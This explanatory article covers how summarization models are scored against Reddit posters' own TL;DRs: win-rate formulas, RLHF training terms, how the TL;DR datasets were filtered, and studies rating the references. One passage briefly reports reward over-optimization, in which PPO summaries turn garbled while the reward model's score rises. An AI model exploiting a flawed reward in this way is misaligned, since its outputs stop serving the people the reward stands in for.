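# Author-written Reddit TL;DRs as the baseline for summarization win rates

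## What a win rate against Reddit TL;DRs measures

"TL;DR" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". On Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits, people who write a long post often add a short summary labeled "TL;DR". Researchers who train language models to summarize use these summaries as a baseline. They give a model the post without its TL;DR, have it write a summary, and ask a judge, either a person or another language model, which of the two is better. The model's win rate is the share of posts on which the judge prefers its summary.

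A summary has no single correct answer, so researchers judge it by comparing it with another summary. Before win rates, the usual shortcut was ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and phrases a model's summary shares with a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested how often human labelers preferred whichever of two summaries had the higher ROUGE score. They did so about 57% of the time when both summaries came from a model trained only to imitate human summaries, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a better model trained on human preferences.

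Asking a judge directly avoids that problem, but the judge needs something to compare with. Every post already has a TL;DR written by its poster, so the reference summary costs nothing. It also stays the same whichever model is being tested, so two models that were never compared directly can, at least in principle, be placed on the same scale.

### The formula

Call the model under evaluation the policy, meaning a rule that turns a post into a summary, and call the poster's own TL;DR the reference summary. For a test set of $N$ posts, let $v_i$ be the judge's verdict on post $i$: 1 if the judge prefers the policy's summary, 0 if the judge prefers the reference. The win rate is the mean verdict:

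$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Some judges must choose a winner, but others can declare a tie, so the win rate needs a rule for ties. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that lets GPT-4 (an OpenAI language model) answer "E" when the two summaries seem equally good. One convention sets $v_i = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for a tie, so that a win rate of 0.5 means parity. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) defines its win rate this way, though it compares prose style rather than summaries. The alternative is to drop the tied posts and divide the wins by the wins plus the losses.

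Suppose a policy wins 50 posts, loses 30 and ties 20. Counting ties as half gives 60%, and excluding them gives 62.5%. In general, if $t$ is the share of tied posts,

$$\mathrm{WR}_{\text{half}} = (1-t)\,\mathrm{WR}_{\text{excluded}} + \tfrac{t}{2}$$

so the half-credit figure never lies further from 50% than the other one. With few ties the difference is negligible. With a judge who ties often, the choice of rule can move the number by several points while the summaries stay exactly the same.

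The formula also ignores margins. The labelers in the 2020 work marked their confidence on a 9-point scale, but a win rate records only which summary they preferred. A policy that wins narrowly on 60 of 100 posts and loses badly on the other 40 scores 60%, the same as a policy that wins by a wide margin on 60 and loses narrowly on 40.

### Terms from training

Papers mostly report this number in order to compare ways of training the policy, and the same few components turn up each time.

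Researchers first train a supervised model (also "SFT model", for supervised fine-tuning). They take a language model that has learned to predict text from the internet and train it further on posts paired with their TL;DRs, so that it learns to write what the poster would have written. The posters' TL;DRs are therefore both its training data and the baseline it is later compared against. If nobody could tell its summaries from the posters' own, its win rate would be about 50%.

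To get beyond imitation, researchers collect human choices. A labeler reads a post and two candidate summaries and picks the better one. From many such choices the reward model learns to give any summary $y$ of a post $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers summary A to summary B depends only on the gap between their scores:

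$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. A TL;DR was one of the two candidates in about 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and they shifted the finished scores so that the TL;DRs averaged zero.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model and writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Too much optimization makes the summaries worse, because the reward model only approximates human preferences. In an example from OpenAI, where the 2020 team worked, a summary of a 28-year-old's post about taking up gymnastics has turned into misspelled, ungrammatical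 text ending in profanity. The usual remedy is a penalty, $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)]$, which keeps the policy $\pi$ close to the supervised model. The researchers detected the decline by having labelers compare summaries from more and less heavily optimized policies with the TL;DRs. As optimization increased, the labelers' preference for the policy's summaries rose at first and then fell, contrary to the reward model's prediction.

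DPO (direct preference optimization) doesn't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one can pursue the same objective by training the policy directly on the preference pairs. Each step makes the preferred summary more likely and the rejected one less likely, and $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ replaces the reward. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the "reference model", normally the supervised model that training started from. It is unrelated to the reference summary.

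### One comparison in full

Stiennon and colleagues print an example from a dating-advice subreddit, which they chose because it is short. A 20-year-old man has his first date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but he says they never actually dated. He met the new girl through mutual friends at a festival a few days ago, and they talked, danced a bit and held hands. He will pick her up and they will cycle for half an hour to the beach, but he has no plan after that. The weather is dry and sunny but not good enough for swimming. He is nervous, excited and a bit scared, and he wants to know what to bring and do.

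The paper sets three summaries beside the post. In paraphrase:

- The poster's own TL;DR (21 words) has him going on a first date after three years in a relationship, heading for the beach, terrified, and asking what to bring and do.
- The supervised model (25 words) has him going to the beach on a date with a girl he met a few days ago, with the same question.
- The model trained with human feedback (28 words) has him going on his first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach, wanting tips on what to do and bring, a bit nervous and excited. It closes with a thank-you.

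The instructions told labelers to judge whether the summary captures the essence of the post, then its clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier items. The poster's TL;DR does not do especially well on these criteria. A stranger who read only the TL;DR would probably think that a three-year relationship had just ended, or that the couple had waited three years for an outing, and "terrified" is stronger than anything in the post. The supervised model's summary avoids this confusion but omits that the man has never been on a date, which is why he is nervous. The human-feedback summary includes that fact, along with the timing and the bicycles, but it leaves out how the two met and adds a courtesy that no reader needs.

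The paper doesn't report a judgment on this trio. A labeler could reasonably prefer the human-feedback summary to the TL;DR, but one who cared most about brevity could prefer the TL;DR. Either way, the judgment counts as a single 1 or 0, and the win rate is the average of many such judgments.

### The result that set the pattern

In the 2020 study, human labelers preferred the summaries of a human-feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. A human-feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both.

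Both figures are easiest to interpret against 50%, the point at which judges prefer the model's summaries as often as the posters' own. At 43%, the large supervised model, which was trained to imitate the posters, fell somewhat short of them. At 61%, the small model surpassed the posters it had first learned from, which is not the goal of imitation alone. The result was persuasive because training on human choices helped more than a tenfold increase in size.

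Each model was compared separately with the Reddit TL;DRs, so the win rates do not measure how often the small model would beat the large one on the same post. A 61% win rate also does not mean that a model has surpassed human summarizers in general. OpenAI wrote at the time that its models had probably not reached human level, because the reference summaries are not the best that people can write.

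The researchers chose Reddit over CNN/DM, the more common test at the time, because CNN/DM's reference summaries were too easy to beat. That dataset pairs news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the "highlights" the sites published alongside them. Labelers gave an article's first three sentences, copied unchanged, an average of 6.23 on a 7-point quality scale, against 5.54 for the highlights. Part of that gap was due to length, since the copied sentences ran about 50% longer, but after a statistical adjustment for length they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. The researchers then read a sample of 143 judgments and found 20 in which the labeler had favored the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that was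 not in the article.

A model could therefore beat the news references by copying. On Reddit posts, copying did poorly in the human evaluations, so a policy had to do some summarizing to score well. This is a good reason to prefer the Reddit data, but it shows only that a trivial method could not beat the TL;DRs, not how good they are. The team did filter the posts and their TL;DRs for quality, keeping about 123,000 of some three million posts.

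### Better than what, and according to whom?

Researchers continued to use author-written TL;DRs as a baseline after moving on from the models first tested against them. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues kept the dataset and baseline but replaced the human labelers with GPT-4. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also uses the original TL;DR as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge to test a new kind of reward model. The paper states both choices in one sentence. Readers need both to interpret a win rate because it depends on what the summaries were compared with and who judged them.

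Papers do not always make the baseline clear. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports TL;DR win rates in a column headed "vs ref", which suggests a comparison with the reference summaries written by Reddit posters. However, its text describes GPT-4 comparing the trained model's outputs with those of the model it started from, which "ref" could also mean, as short for "reference model". The column also has a row for the supervised starting model, which on the second reading would be compared with itself. The first reading therefore seems likelier, but the wording leaves room for doubt about what the win rates measure, since outperforming the posters' summaries is quite different from improving on the starting model.

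A model's win rate against "human" summaries depends on which human summaries are used. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human-written summaries from other datasets with summaries from five current language models. Crowd workers preferred the human summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. The models' win rates were therefore roughly 10% to 34%, well below that of a 1.3-billion-parameter model against Reddit posters' TL;DRs in 2020. The newer models were compared with much stronger human summaries, on different texts, so their lower win rates don't show that summarization models have got worse.

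Even trained human judges following the same instructions disagree. In the comparisons behind the 61% and 43%, two labelers who saw the same pair of summaries agreed 73% of the time. The kind of judge also affects the win rate, and *GVPO++* (2026) reports results on the Reddit data from a reward model, several large language models, and crowd workers. The reward model's results warrant the most caution, because it also scored the summaries the policies trained on. A policy trained on a model's scores tends to do well when that model picks the winner, whether or not a human reader would agree.

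## How the TL;DRs were collected and filtered

In 2017, a group at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar in Germany collected about four million TL;DRs written by Reddit users. OpenAI filtered a version of that collection for its 2020 study and used the TL;DRs it kept as references. In papers on preference training, "the TL;DR dataset" usually refers to OpenAI's selection.

### From two billion posts to four million pairs

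In 2017 nearly all the large datasets for training summarizers came from news. *TL;DR* (Völske, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) introduced Webis-TLDR-17, a dataset collected from Reddit to provide more varied material. Readers first left "TL;DR" under long posts as a complaint, and writers began adding a summary before anyone could complain.

They started with submissions (posts that open a thread) and comments from 2006 to 2016, and narrowed them down in stages:

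| What remained | Submissions | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 286,168,475 | 1,659,361,605 |
| Posts with "tl" and "dr" at most three characters apart | 2,081,363 | 3,755,345 |
| Posts with one of 33 accepted spellings | 2,002,684 | 3,412,371 |
| Posts not written by bots | 1,894,094 | 3,379,287 |
| Usable pairs of post and summary | 1,667,129 | 2,377,372 |

The first search was loose because people spell "TL;DR" in many ways. The team then looked at examples of the 100 most frequent variants and kept 33 that reliably introduced a summary, including "tldr", "tl:dr" and typos such as "tl;sdr".

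Some Reddit accounts are bots, and a few of these post automatic TL;DRs. The team removed them using a list that Reddit users maintain and by inspecting account names that contain "bot". A bot that was not on the list and had an ordinary name could have been missed, so some references may not be human writing. The posts date from 2016 or earlier, so no poster had a modern language model write the TL;DR.

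Finally, the team split each post at the marker, using the text before it as the content and the text after it as the summary. They discarded posts with more than one TL;DR, posts whose summary was not shorter than the content, and posts with fewer than two words before the marker or none after it. This removed 12% of the remaining submissions and 30% of the remaining comments. Many of the removed comments probably used "tl;dr" in its original sense, as a complaint, and had no text to summarize.

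Cutting each post at the TL;DR marker excludes posts that open with their TL;DR, because they have no text before the marker. It also makes anything the poster wrote after the TL;DR, such as a later note thanking people for their replies, part of the summary. Submission summaries have a median length of 22 words, but the longest is 3,526 words.

### What the check of 1,000 pairs tested

Völske and colleagues read 1,000 randomly selected pairs and found 95% of them "correct". A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. They don't define "correct", but they describe the check as the last of many on the precision of the selection, so it most likely means that the pipeline had found a real TL;DR and split the post in the right place. In a later description of the dataset, *Task Proposal* (2018), Syed, Völske and colleagues wrote that at least 95% of the samples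 were of "sufficient quality", which sounds like a stronger claim, but they don't define that either.

The 95% is not the share of good summaries. One of the two example pairs in the 2017 paper comes from someone assembling a travel kit. They already have a kettle and an AeroPress (a hand-operated coffee maker) and want a grinder that fits inside the AeroPress. In the TL;DR, they ask which grinder fits in an AeroPress. The pipeline extracted this pair correctly, but someone who read only the TL;DR would not learn about the kettle or the travel kit.

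### Summaries, questions, verdicts and jokes

Völske and colleagues observed that some TL;DRs are what they call "true" summaries, while others ask a question, like the one about the grinder, request help, or give a judgment or conclusion. Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, also found jokes, sarcasm, attempts to grab attention, and replies to earlier posts that the dataset does not include. The TL;DR for one post about a neglected dog with skin problems was "Onions".

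To estimate how many TL;DRs are true summaries, the 2017 team extracted the noun phrases from each post and its TL;DR and counted the pairs with at least one phrase in common. They found 966,430 such pairs, or 24% of the total (35% of the submissions and 16% of the comments). The team calls this a lower bound because a good summary can use different words from the post. For example, a post about a landlord and a deposit might have the TL;DR "never seeing that money again", which summarizes the post but would not be counted.

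The test can also pass TL;DRs that are not summaries. The grinder question would probably pass because it repeats "AeroPress" from the post. The 966,430 is therefore a rough estimate that leaves out a large, unknown number of true summaries, and it is not evidence that three quarters of the TL;DRs are not summaries.

The team counted a TL;DR as a question if it contained a question mark and one of 21 question words, such as "what" or "should". This yielded 78,710 pairs, about 2%. Some of these TL;DRs are also true summaries. The TL;DR of the dating post described earlier would count as a question because it ends by asking what to bring and do, but its first half describes the situation. In an advice forum, the question is often the reason for the post, so a summary without it would be worse.

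### OpenAI's two rounds of filtering

OpenAI started from a reduced version of the four million pairs. The code repository of Stiennon and colleagues links to *Dataset for generating TL;DR* (2018), which has 3,084,410 pairs and was prepared for a summarization contest called the TL;DR challenge. Syed and colleagues, who organized the contest, had limited the dataset to posts of 100 to 400 words and summaries of 10 to 200 words, so it no longer included one-word TL;DRs.

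In the first round, Stiennon and colleagues filtered by the post and ignored the quality of its TL;DR. They:

- removed duplicates, after finding nearly 20,000 posts with exactly the same text as another;
- extracted the TL;DRs again with more careful rules, and dropped all comments;
- kept only posts from a list of subreddits that the general population can understand;
- removed posts whose titles began with a variant of "Edit" or "Update", since these usually continue an earlier post that the reader has not seen;
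- removed posts on certain topics, such as graphic sex or suicide;
- removed posts longer than 512 tokens, so that the rest would fit into the models' input. (A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word.)

This left 287,790 posts. The team used them for PPO, which needs posts to summarize but no reference summaries.

In the second round, the team removed TL;DRs that began with a variant of "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", contained too much profanity, or were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. The profanity rule probably removed some TL;DRs, since Völske and colleagues had found offensive words in 299,145 of their summaries. After this round 123,169 posts remained, 43% of the 287,790 and 4% of the three million.

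Most of the posts left after filtering are about relationships. r/relationships supplies 54% of the training posts, and r/relationship_advice, r/dating_advice and r/BreakUps bring the share to 65%. The largest other sources are r/AskReddit, with 13%, and r/tifu, where people describe their own mistakes, with 7%. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that this is a narrow domain. They took some reassurance from their models also summarizing news articles well, but that result doesn't show how good the baseline is. A win rate on this dataset mostly reflects how a policy compares with people summarizing posts about their own relationships, who may be better or worse at it than people who post about software or politics.

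### Why the length limits matter

OpenAI set upper and lower limits because its trained policies tended to write summaries close to the maximum length, and the team wanted enough references of similar length to separate the effect of length from that of quality in a later analysis. The team had also noticed that TL;DRs shorter than 16 tokens were usually poor.

They later scored the discarded TL;DRs with their reward model, which rated them more than 0.5 nats worse on average than the ones they kept. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, and the reward model's scores are on that scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 between two summaries of the same post gives

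$$\frac{P(\text{kept} \succ \text{discarded})}{P(\text{discarded} \succ \text{kept})} = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65, \qquad P(\text{kept} \succ \text{discarded}) = \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$$

A policy whose summaries were exactly as good as the TL;DRs OpenAI kept would have a 50% win rate against them. Against references 0.5 nats worse on every post, its win rate would be about 62%. The filtering made the baseline harder to beat, so the same model should have a higher win rate against unfiltered references.

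The finding covers all the TL;DRs removed in the second round, including those with profanity or an "Edit" at the start, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. It also relies on the reward model's scores, with no human ratings of the discarded TL;DRs. Policies trained on those scores drifted toward the maximum length, which suggests that the reward model favored longer summaries. Some of the 0.5 nats may therefore reflect the TL;DRs' length rather than their quality.

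### What the filters cannot catch

OpenAI's filters check where a post appeared, how it begins, which words it contains and how long it is, but none compares the TL;DR with the post. A politely worded 30-token TL;DR can pass the filters and still leave out the main point, add a fact that isn't in the post, dwell on a side issue, or make sense only to someone who has read the post.

Bommasani and Cardie found all of these defects when they read examples from ten summarization datasets, including the three-million-pair version of TL;DR. They estimated that at least 20% of its pairs were substantially below par, the worst result of the ten. The estimate appears to come from 40 pairs, ten from each of four tenths of the data: the most compressed, the least compressed, and those whose summaries reused the least and the most wording from the post. They judged 8, 3, 8 and 5 of these pairs, respectively,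 to be poor. If the four tenths do not overlap and every other pair is fine, 24% of the dataset is poor. The 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for OpenAI's filtered set of 123,169 posts, because the samples were small and OpenAI's filters would have removed some of the bad pairs.

Some bad references still survived. The dating TL;DR, which misleadingly mentions three years in a relationship, passes every filter. So does one from a driver in the Netherlands who wrote to r/legaladvice after a collision. In it, the driver suspects the other driver was speeding and asks how to get an investigation. The labeler, who read it before seeing the post, noted "Unclear what happened," but still preferred it to the model's summary, which was more garbled. Crowd workers who scored posters' own TL;DRs for *Towards Summarization for Social Media* (Syed, Völske and colleagues, 2019) also complained most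 often about missing context.

A filter that compares the post with its TL;DR can still make mistakes. In *TLDR9+*, Sotudeh, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2021) collected more than nine million newer and older pairs from Reddit. They then created a smaller set, TLDRHQ (for "high quality"), by keeping only pairs in which at least one sentence of the post had enough ROUGE overlap with the TL;DR. This rule would reject "Onions", but it can also reject a good paraphrase, and it would accept a misleading TL;DR that reuses the post's words.

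### Finding out which version and split a paper used

The name of the dataset is not enough. Völske and colleagues used "Webis-TLDR-17" for four million pairs, while the 2019 contest report uses it for three million. Reddit TIFU, a separate and much smaller dataset, also contains TL;DRs. The number of pairs is usually the quickest clue:

| Dataset | Pairs | Other clues |
|---|---|---|
| Webis-TLDR-17 | 4,044,501 | Includes comments; no test set |
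| TL;DR challenge version | 3,084,410 | Posts average 211 words, summaries 25 |
| OpenAI, posts filtered | 287,790 | No 24–48 token limit on references |
| OpenAI, posts and TL;DRs filtered | 123,169 | "tldr_3_filtered" in the file path |
| TLDR9+ | 9,227,437 | Posts up to 2021 |
| TLDRHQ | 1,671,099 | Filtered by word overlap |
| Reddit TIFU, with TL;DRs | 42,139 | Posts about blunders |

Public copies can differ from these counts. The *Dataset Card for Reddit Webis-TLDR-17* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 3,848,330 pairs. The card for Hugging Face's *TL;DR Dataset*, a copy made for a popular training library, doesn't give the source version or the filters. When a card omits these details, the reader has to open the data or the script that generated it, count the rows and measure the references. The references in OpenAI's fully filtered version have at most 48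 tokens when measured with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports a maximum of 53 for the same references with a different tokenizer, so a maximum slightly above 48 is not a concern.

OpenAI's separate file of human comparisons is easy to confuse with the references. Its summaries can be up to 169 tokens long, and only those labeled "ref" are the posters' own. If a paper uses the "chosen" summary from this file as its baseline, that baseline is often another model's output.

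*Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a Weights & Biases tutorial on reproducing the 2020 work, lists 116,722 training posts, 6,447 validation posts and 6,553 test posts in OpenAI's fully filtered release. The training and validation posts add up to the 123,169 in OpenAI's paper, so that total excludes the test posts. Stiennon and colleagues used 1,913 of the validation posts to choose between models and left them out of the final evaluation. In the comparison file, "valid1" marks posts used for choosing models and "valid2" marks those reserved for final results.

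Other projects use the splits differently. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues report their win rates on the validation posts, while the tutorial uses those posts as prompts for PPO and picks its final model by the average reward on them. Because that model was trained on the validation posts, a fair evaluation would need the test posts.

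## How good the reference summaries are

At least four research groups have had people rate the TL;DRs that Reddit posters wrote for their own posts. Overall, the raters found them usable but uneven. Raters in a 2019 summarization contest ranked them at or near the top against the models, but different raters in 2022 ranked them below the output of a fairly small model. Only one of the four groups, at OpenAI, rated TL;DRs from the filtered dataset that papers on preference training usually refer to, so the other groups' results apply only roughly to that dataset.

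### Against the models of 2019

Syed and colleagues, who ran the TL;DR challenge, picked 100 posts at random from its test set. Each post had seven summaries: the poster's TL;DR, one from each of the five contest models, and one from a simple baseline model the organizers built. Experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, judged the summaries in two tasks, with three workers for each item.

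In one task, workers saw a post with all seven summaries in random order. They scored each summary from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good) and explained each score. The posters' TL;DRs tied with the best model, tldr-bottom-up, and scored higher than the rest. In the other task, workers saw one summary at a time and rated its sufficiency (whether it captured the main point) and its text quality, each on three levels. Here the TL;DRs ranked first, with no tie.

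The table shows how many summaries, out of 100, a majority of workers put in the top level of each scale. The last two columns count the written reasons from the scoring task, out of 300 for each source.

| Source | Average words | Sufficient | Well written | No major complaint | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posters | 26.1 | 90 | 85 | 178 | 69 |
| tldr-bottom-up | 37.3 | 73 | 71 | 137 | 61 |
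| transf-seq2seq | 14.5 | 69 | 95 | 128 | 102 |

The posters' TL;DRs look worse in the workers' written reasons than in the rankings. Of the 300 reasons, 178 contained no major complaint, but the other 122 (41%) did, and Syed and colleagues count those as negative in their conference slides. Missing context was by far the most common complaint. Workers also called some TL;DRs too simple (14 comments), incoherent (12) or factually wrong (11). The tldr-bottom-up summaries, which were 11 words longer on average, drew slightly fewer complaints about missing context than the posters' did.

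Workers found 90 of the 100 TL;DRs sufficient, yet they complained in 41% of their comments. One reason for the gap is that a majority vote hides the third worker's dissent. If all three workers had always agreed with the majority, the TL;DRs would have averaged 2.88 out of 3 for sufficiency, but the reported average is 2.52. A worker could also give a decent score and still complain, as in the comment "basic theme is present but not much context". The 122 negative comments therefore show that people who had just read the post often noticed something missing, not that 41% of the TL;DRs were bad.

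The TL;DRs also competed against models that were weak by later standards. The contest models mostly copied from the post, and the organizers' baseline produced about five words per summary and received no positive comments. Ranking first against them shows that the TL;DRs were reasonable summaries, but much better ones could exist. The organizers described the TL;DRs as noisy and noted that a poster's version is not always the best summary of the post.

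### OpenAI's four scales

Stiennon and colleagues had trained labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales, or "axes":

- Coherence: how easy the summary is to understand on its own. Phrasing that makes it a bit hard to follow means a 4.
- Accuracy: whether the post supports what the summary says. Any statement that is not in the post, however small, limits the score to 5, and a substantial one lowers it to 4.
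- Coverage: whether a reader gets the information needed to understand the situation. One important omission means a 4. The summary should also serve the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.
- Overall quality: how well the summary represents the post. A 7 means that it is excellent and hard to improve, and a 4 means that it is okay but needs significant work.

The labelers gave a 7 for overall quality to 23% of the posters' TL;DRs, 20% of the summaries from a supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, and 45% of those from a human-feedback model of the same size. The supervised model had learned to imitate the posters, and it nearly matched them by this measure.

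The labelers saw room for improvement in 77% of the references, but this doesn't mean that 77% were poor. The labelers set a high bar for a 7, and the percentages describe only the top of the scale, so many of the other references may have received a 5 or a 6.

Most of the room for improvement was probably in coverage. Coverage tracked overall quality closely across the models, and the human-feedback model's largest gain over the supervised model was in coverage. Coherence mattered less because every model scored high on it. The human-feedback model's summaries were also longer, which gave them more space to cover the post.

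The paper prints full ratings for three posts from r/relationships, without picking favorable cases:

| Post | Reference: overall | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage | Human-feedback model: overall | Supervised model: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot to give the boss a work schedule | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsure whether they are a couple | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Boyfriend plays a video game too much | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

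The second reference lost points on accuracy. In the post, an 18-year-old who has been on a few dates with a classmate can't tell whether she thinks of them as a couple. His TL;DR says that the feelings were "obviously mutual" and that they took it slow because of exams. The post mentions exams but doesn't say that exams slowed anything down, and it describes a failed kiss that makes "obviously mutual" doubtful. The TL;DR got a 4 for accuracy, the score given in the instructions for a substantial unsupported statement. It still got a 6 overall, so the labeler didn't think the additions ruined the summary.

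### Conflicting results from r/tifu

Two other groups used Reddit TIFU, the smaller dataset of posts about people's own blunders. *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a summarization model of the same name with 568 million parameters. To compare its summaries with human-written ones, the researchers took 100 posts and had three Mechanical Turk workers rate four summaries of each, from 1 (poor) to 5 (great), then used the median rating for each summary.

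The posters' TL;DRs averaged 3.2. Two versions of PEGASUS, pretrained on different text, averaged 3.2 and 3.1, and a model without pretraining averaged 1.4. In a second experiment, with fewer ratings per model, the TL;DRs averaged 3.3 and the fully trained PEGASUS 2.8. That difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and they concluded that the model had reached human level. Stiennon and colleagues cite the same paper as finding the model's outputs worse than the references, which fits the second experiment better than the first.

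The workers gave the Reddit TL;DRs 3.2 out of 5, similar to the 3.0 to 3.2 they gave human summaries of news articles in the same experiments. There is no sign here that Reddit posters did worse than the people who wrote the news summaries.

Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) reached a harsher result in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, which tested whether people write better summaries when they start from an existing one. They hired freelancers with writing experience to summarize 120 posts from Reddit TIFU. Some edited the posters' TL;DRs, some edited summaries from PEGASUS, and others wrote from scratch. A separate group of workers rated these summaries, the unedited TL;DRs and PEGASUS summaries, and a decoy made of two random sentences from news articles. Each summary was rated by five workers on the same four scales that OpenAI had used.

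Raters scored the posters' TL;DRs lower overall than everything except the decoy. The TL;DRs were rated significantly lower than the unedited PEGASUS summaries (p = 0.02), and the summaries that freelancers wrote from scratch scored highest. On news articles, the original human summaries were rated higher than the model's, so the raters did not simply prefer machine-written text.

The freelancers took significantly longer to edit a poster's TL;DR than to write a new summary, and they found editing it harder than editing the model's version. Lai and colleagues suggest this was because the TL;DRs were poorly written, and they observe that many add details that are not in the post.

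Those added details may also explain why the two studies disagree about the same dataset and nearly the same model. The workers in the 2019 study gave a single score for "quality", which they could define for themselves. The workers in the 2022 study used OpenAI's criteria, under which an unsupported detail lowers the score. Neither study tested this explanation, and differences in the posts or the workers could also have contributed.

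The 2022 result is the strongest evidence against the quality of the posters' TL;DRs, but it may not apply fully to the usual baseline. Only a small share of OpenAI's training posts come from r/tifu, and the Reddit TIFU dataset doesn't apply OpenAI's limits on TL;DR length.

### A weak reference and a strong one

The quality of the references varies from post to post, and averages don't show how much. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues print several posts with the poster's TL;DR, summaries from one-billion-parameter models, and a larger reward model's score for each. Two of the posts show the variation clearly.

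In the first, a 22-year-old writes to r/AskReddit under the title "How do you get someone out of your head?" They have been with their girlfriend for five years and recently moved in with her, but they have fallen for a friend who has a boyfriend and suspects nothing. The girlfriend noticed something was wrong and made the poster tell her, and the couple agreed to spend a week apart. The feelings began three months ago, and the poster is desperate for them to stop.

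The poster's TL;DR is a string of fragments: "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it". It ends by saying that the poster wants the feelings to go away but they don't. The fragments make sense to anyone who has read the post, but other readers have to guess whether the long relationship is still going on and whom the poster told about the feelings. The TL;DR also omits the poster's question about how to forget someone. The PPO model's summary mentions the five years with the girlfriend, the feelings for someone else, and the question of what to do. The reward model scored the reference at -1.66 and the PPO summary at 2.87.

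The second post comes from r/pettyrevenge. The poster's mother woke them at 8:30 by turning up the TV to hear it over her exercise bike. She refused to turn it down, although the poster paid rent and always used headphones. The poster blocked the bedroom door with a dresser drawer and played "Gangnam Style" on repeat, with enough bass to shake the walls. The mother shut off the internet, but the poster thought the revenge was worth it.

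This TL;DR is a full sentence covering the loud TV, the mother's indifference to the poster's own consideration, and the revenge with the song and the bass. It leaves out only the ending. The reward model gave it 1.34 and the PPO summary 1.33, practically a tie.

A human reader would probably not call it a tie. The PPO summary attributes the noise that shook the walls to the mother, but it was the poster's music. It also leaves out the revenge, which is the point of the story, though it includes the lost internet connection. The PPO summary would lose many points on OpenAI's accuracy and coverage scales.

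The same paper shows scores for two more posts, one about a girlfriend who kissed two people at a Halloween party and one about pain when running after a pregnancy:

| Post | Reference | Supervised | DPO | PPO | PPO minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings for a friend | -1.66 | -3.42 | 1.35 | 2.87 | 4.53 |
| Loud TV | 1.34 | -3.99 | -0.68 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Halloween party | 0.11 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 3.73 | 3.62 |
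| Running after pregnancy | 2.43 | 0.24 | 3.19 | 4.82 | 2.39 |

The last column is the safest one to compare across posts. A reward model learns from pairs of summaries of the same post, so if it adds a constant $c(x)$ to every summary of post $x$, the constant cancels:

$$\big[r(x,y_A)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_B)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)$$

Training therefore does little to make a score of 2.43 on one post comparable with 0.11 on another. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 4.53 between two summaries of the same post implies that a labeler would choose the higher-scoring one, here the PPO summary, about 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues found their reward models imperfectly calibrated, so the 99% is not a reliable forecast of what people would choose.

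Reward models can also score references very inaccurately. Stiennon and colleagues paired each reference with three random sentences from the post. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the reference higher only 59.5% of the time, although human labelers rated summaries made of copied sentences poorly. A bias toward longer summaries probably explains some of this. The scores in the table are useful for finding contrasting examples, but the texts themselves are better evidence of how good the references are.

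### Written for someone who can see the post

Posters and labelers have different standards for a TL;DR. On Reddit, a TL;DR appears on the same page as the title and the full post, and the poster wants replies, sympathy or a laugh. OpenAI's labelers judged how well a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. A TL;DR that works well on Reddit can therefore be a poor summary by OpenAI's standard.

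Some TL;DRs rely on the post's title. The poster who couldn't forget a friend had already asked the question in the title and had little reason to repeat it. The models also get the title as input, but if training on human preferences goes well, they learn to write summaries that make sense without it. A reference that leaves out the question then looks incomplete next to a model's summary that includes it.

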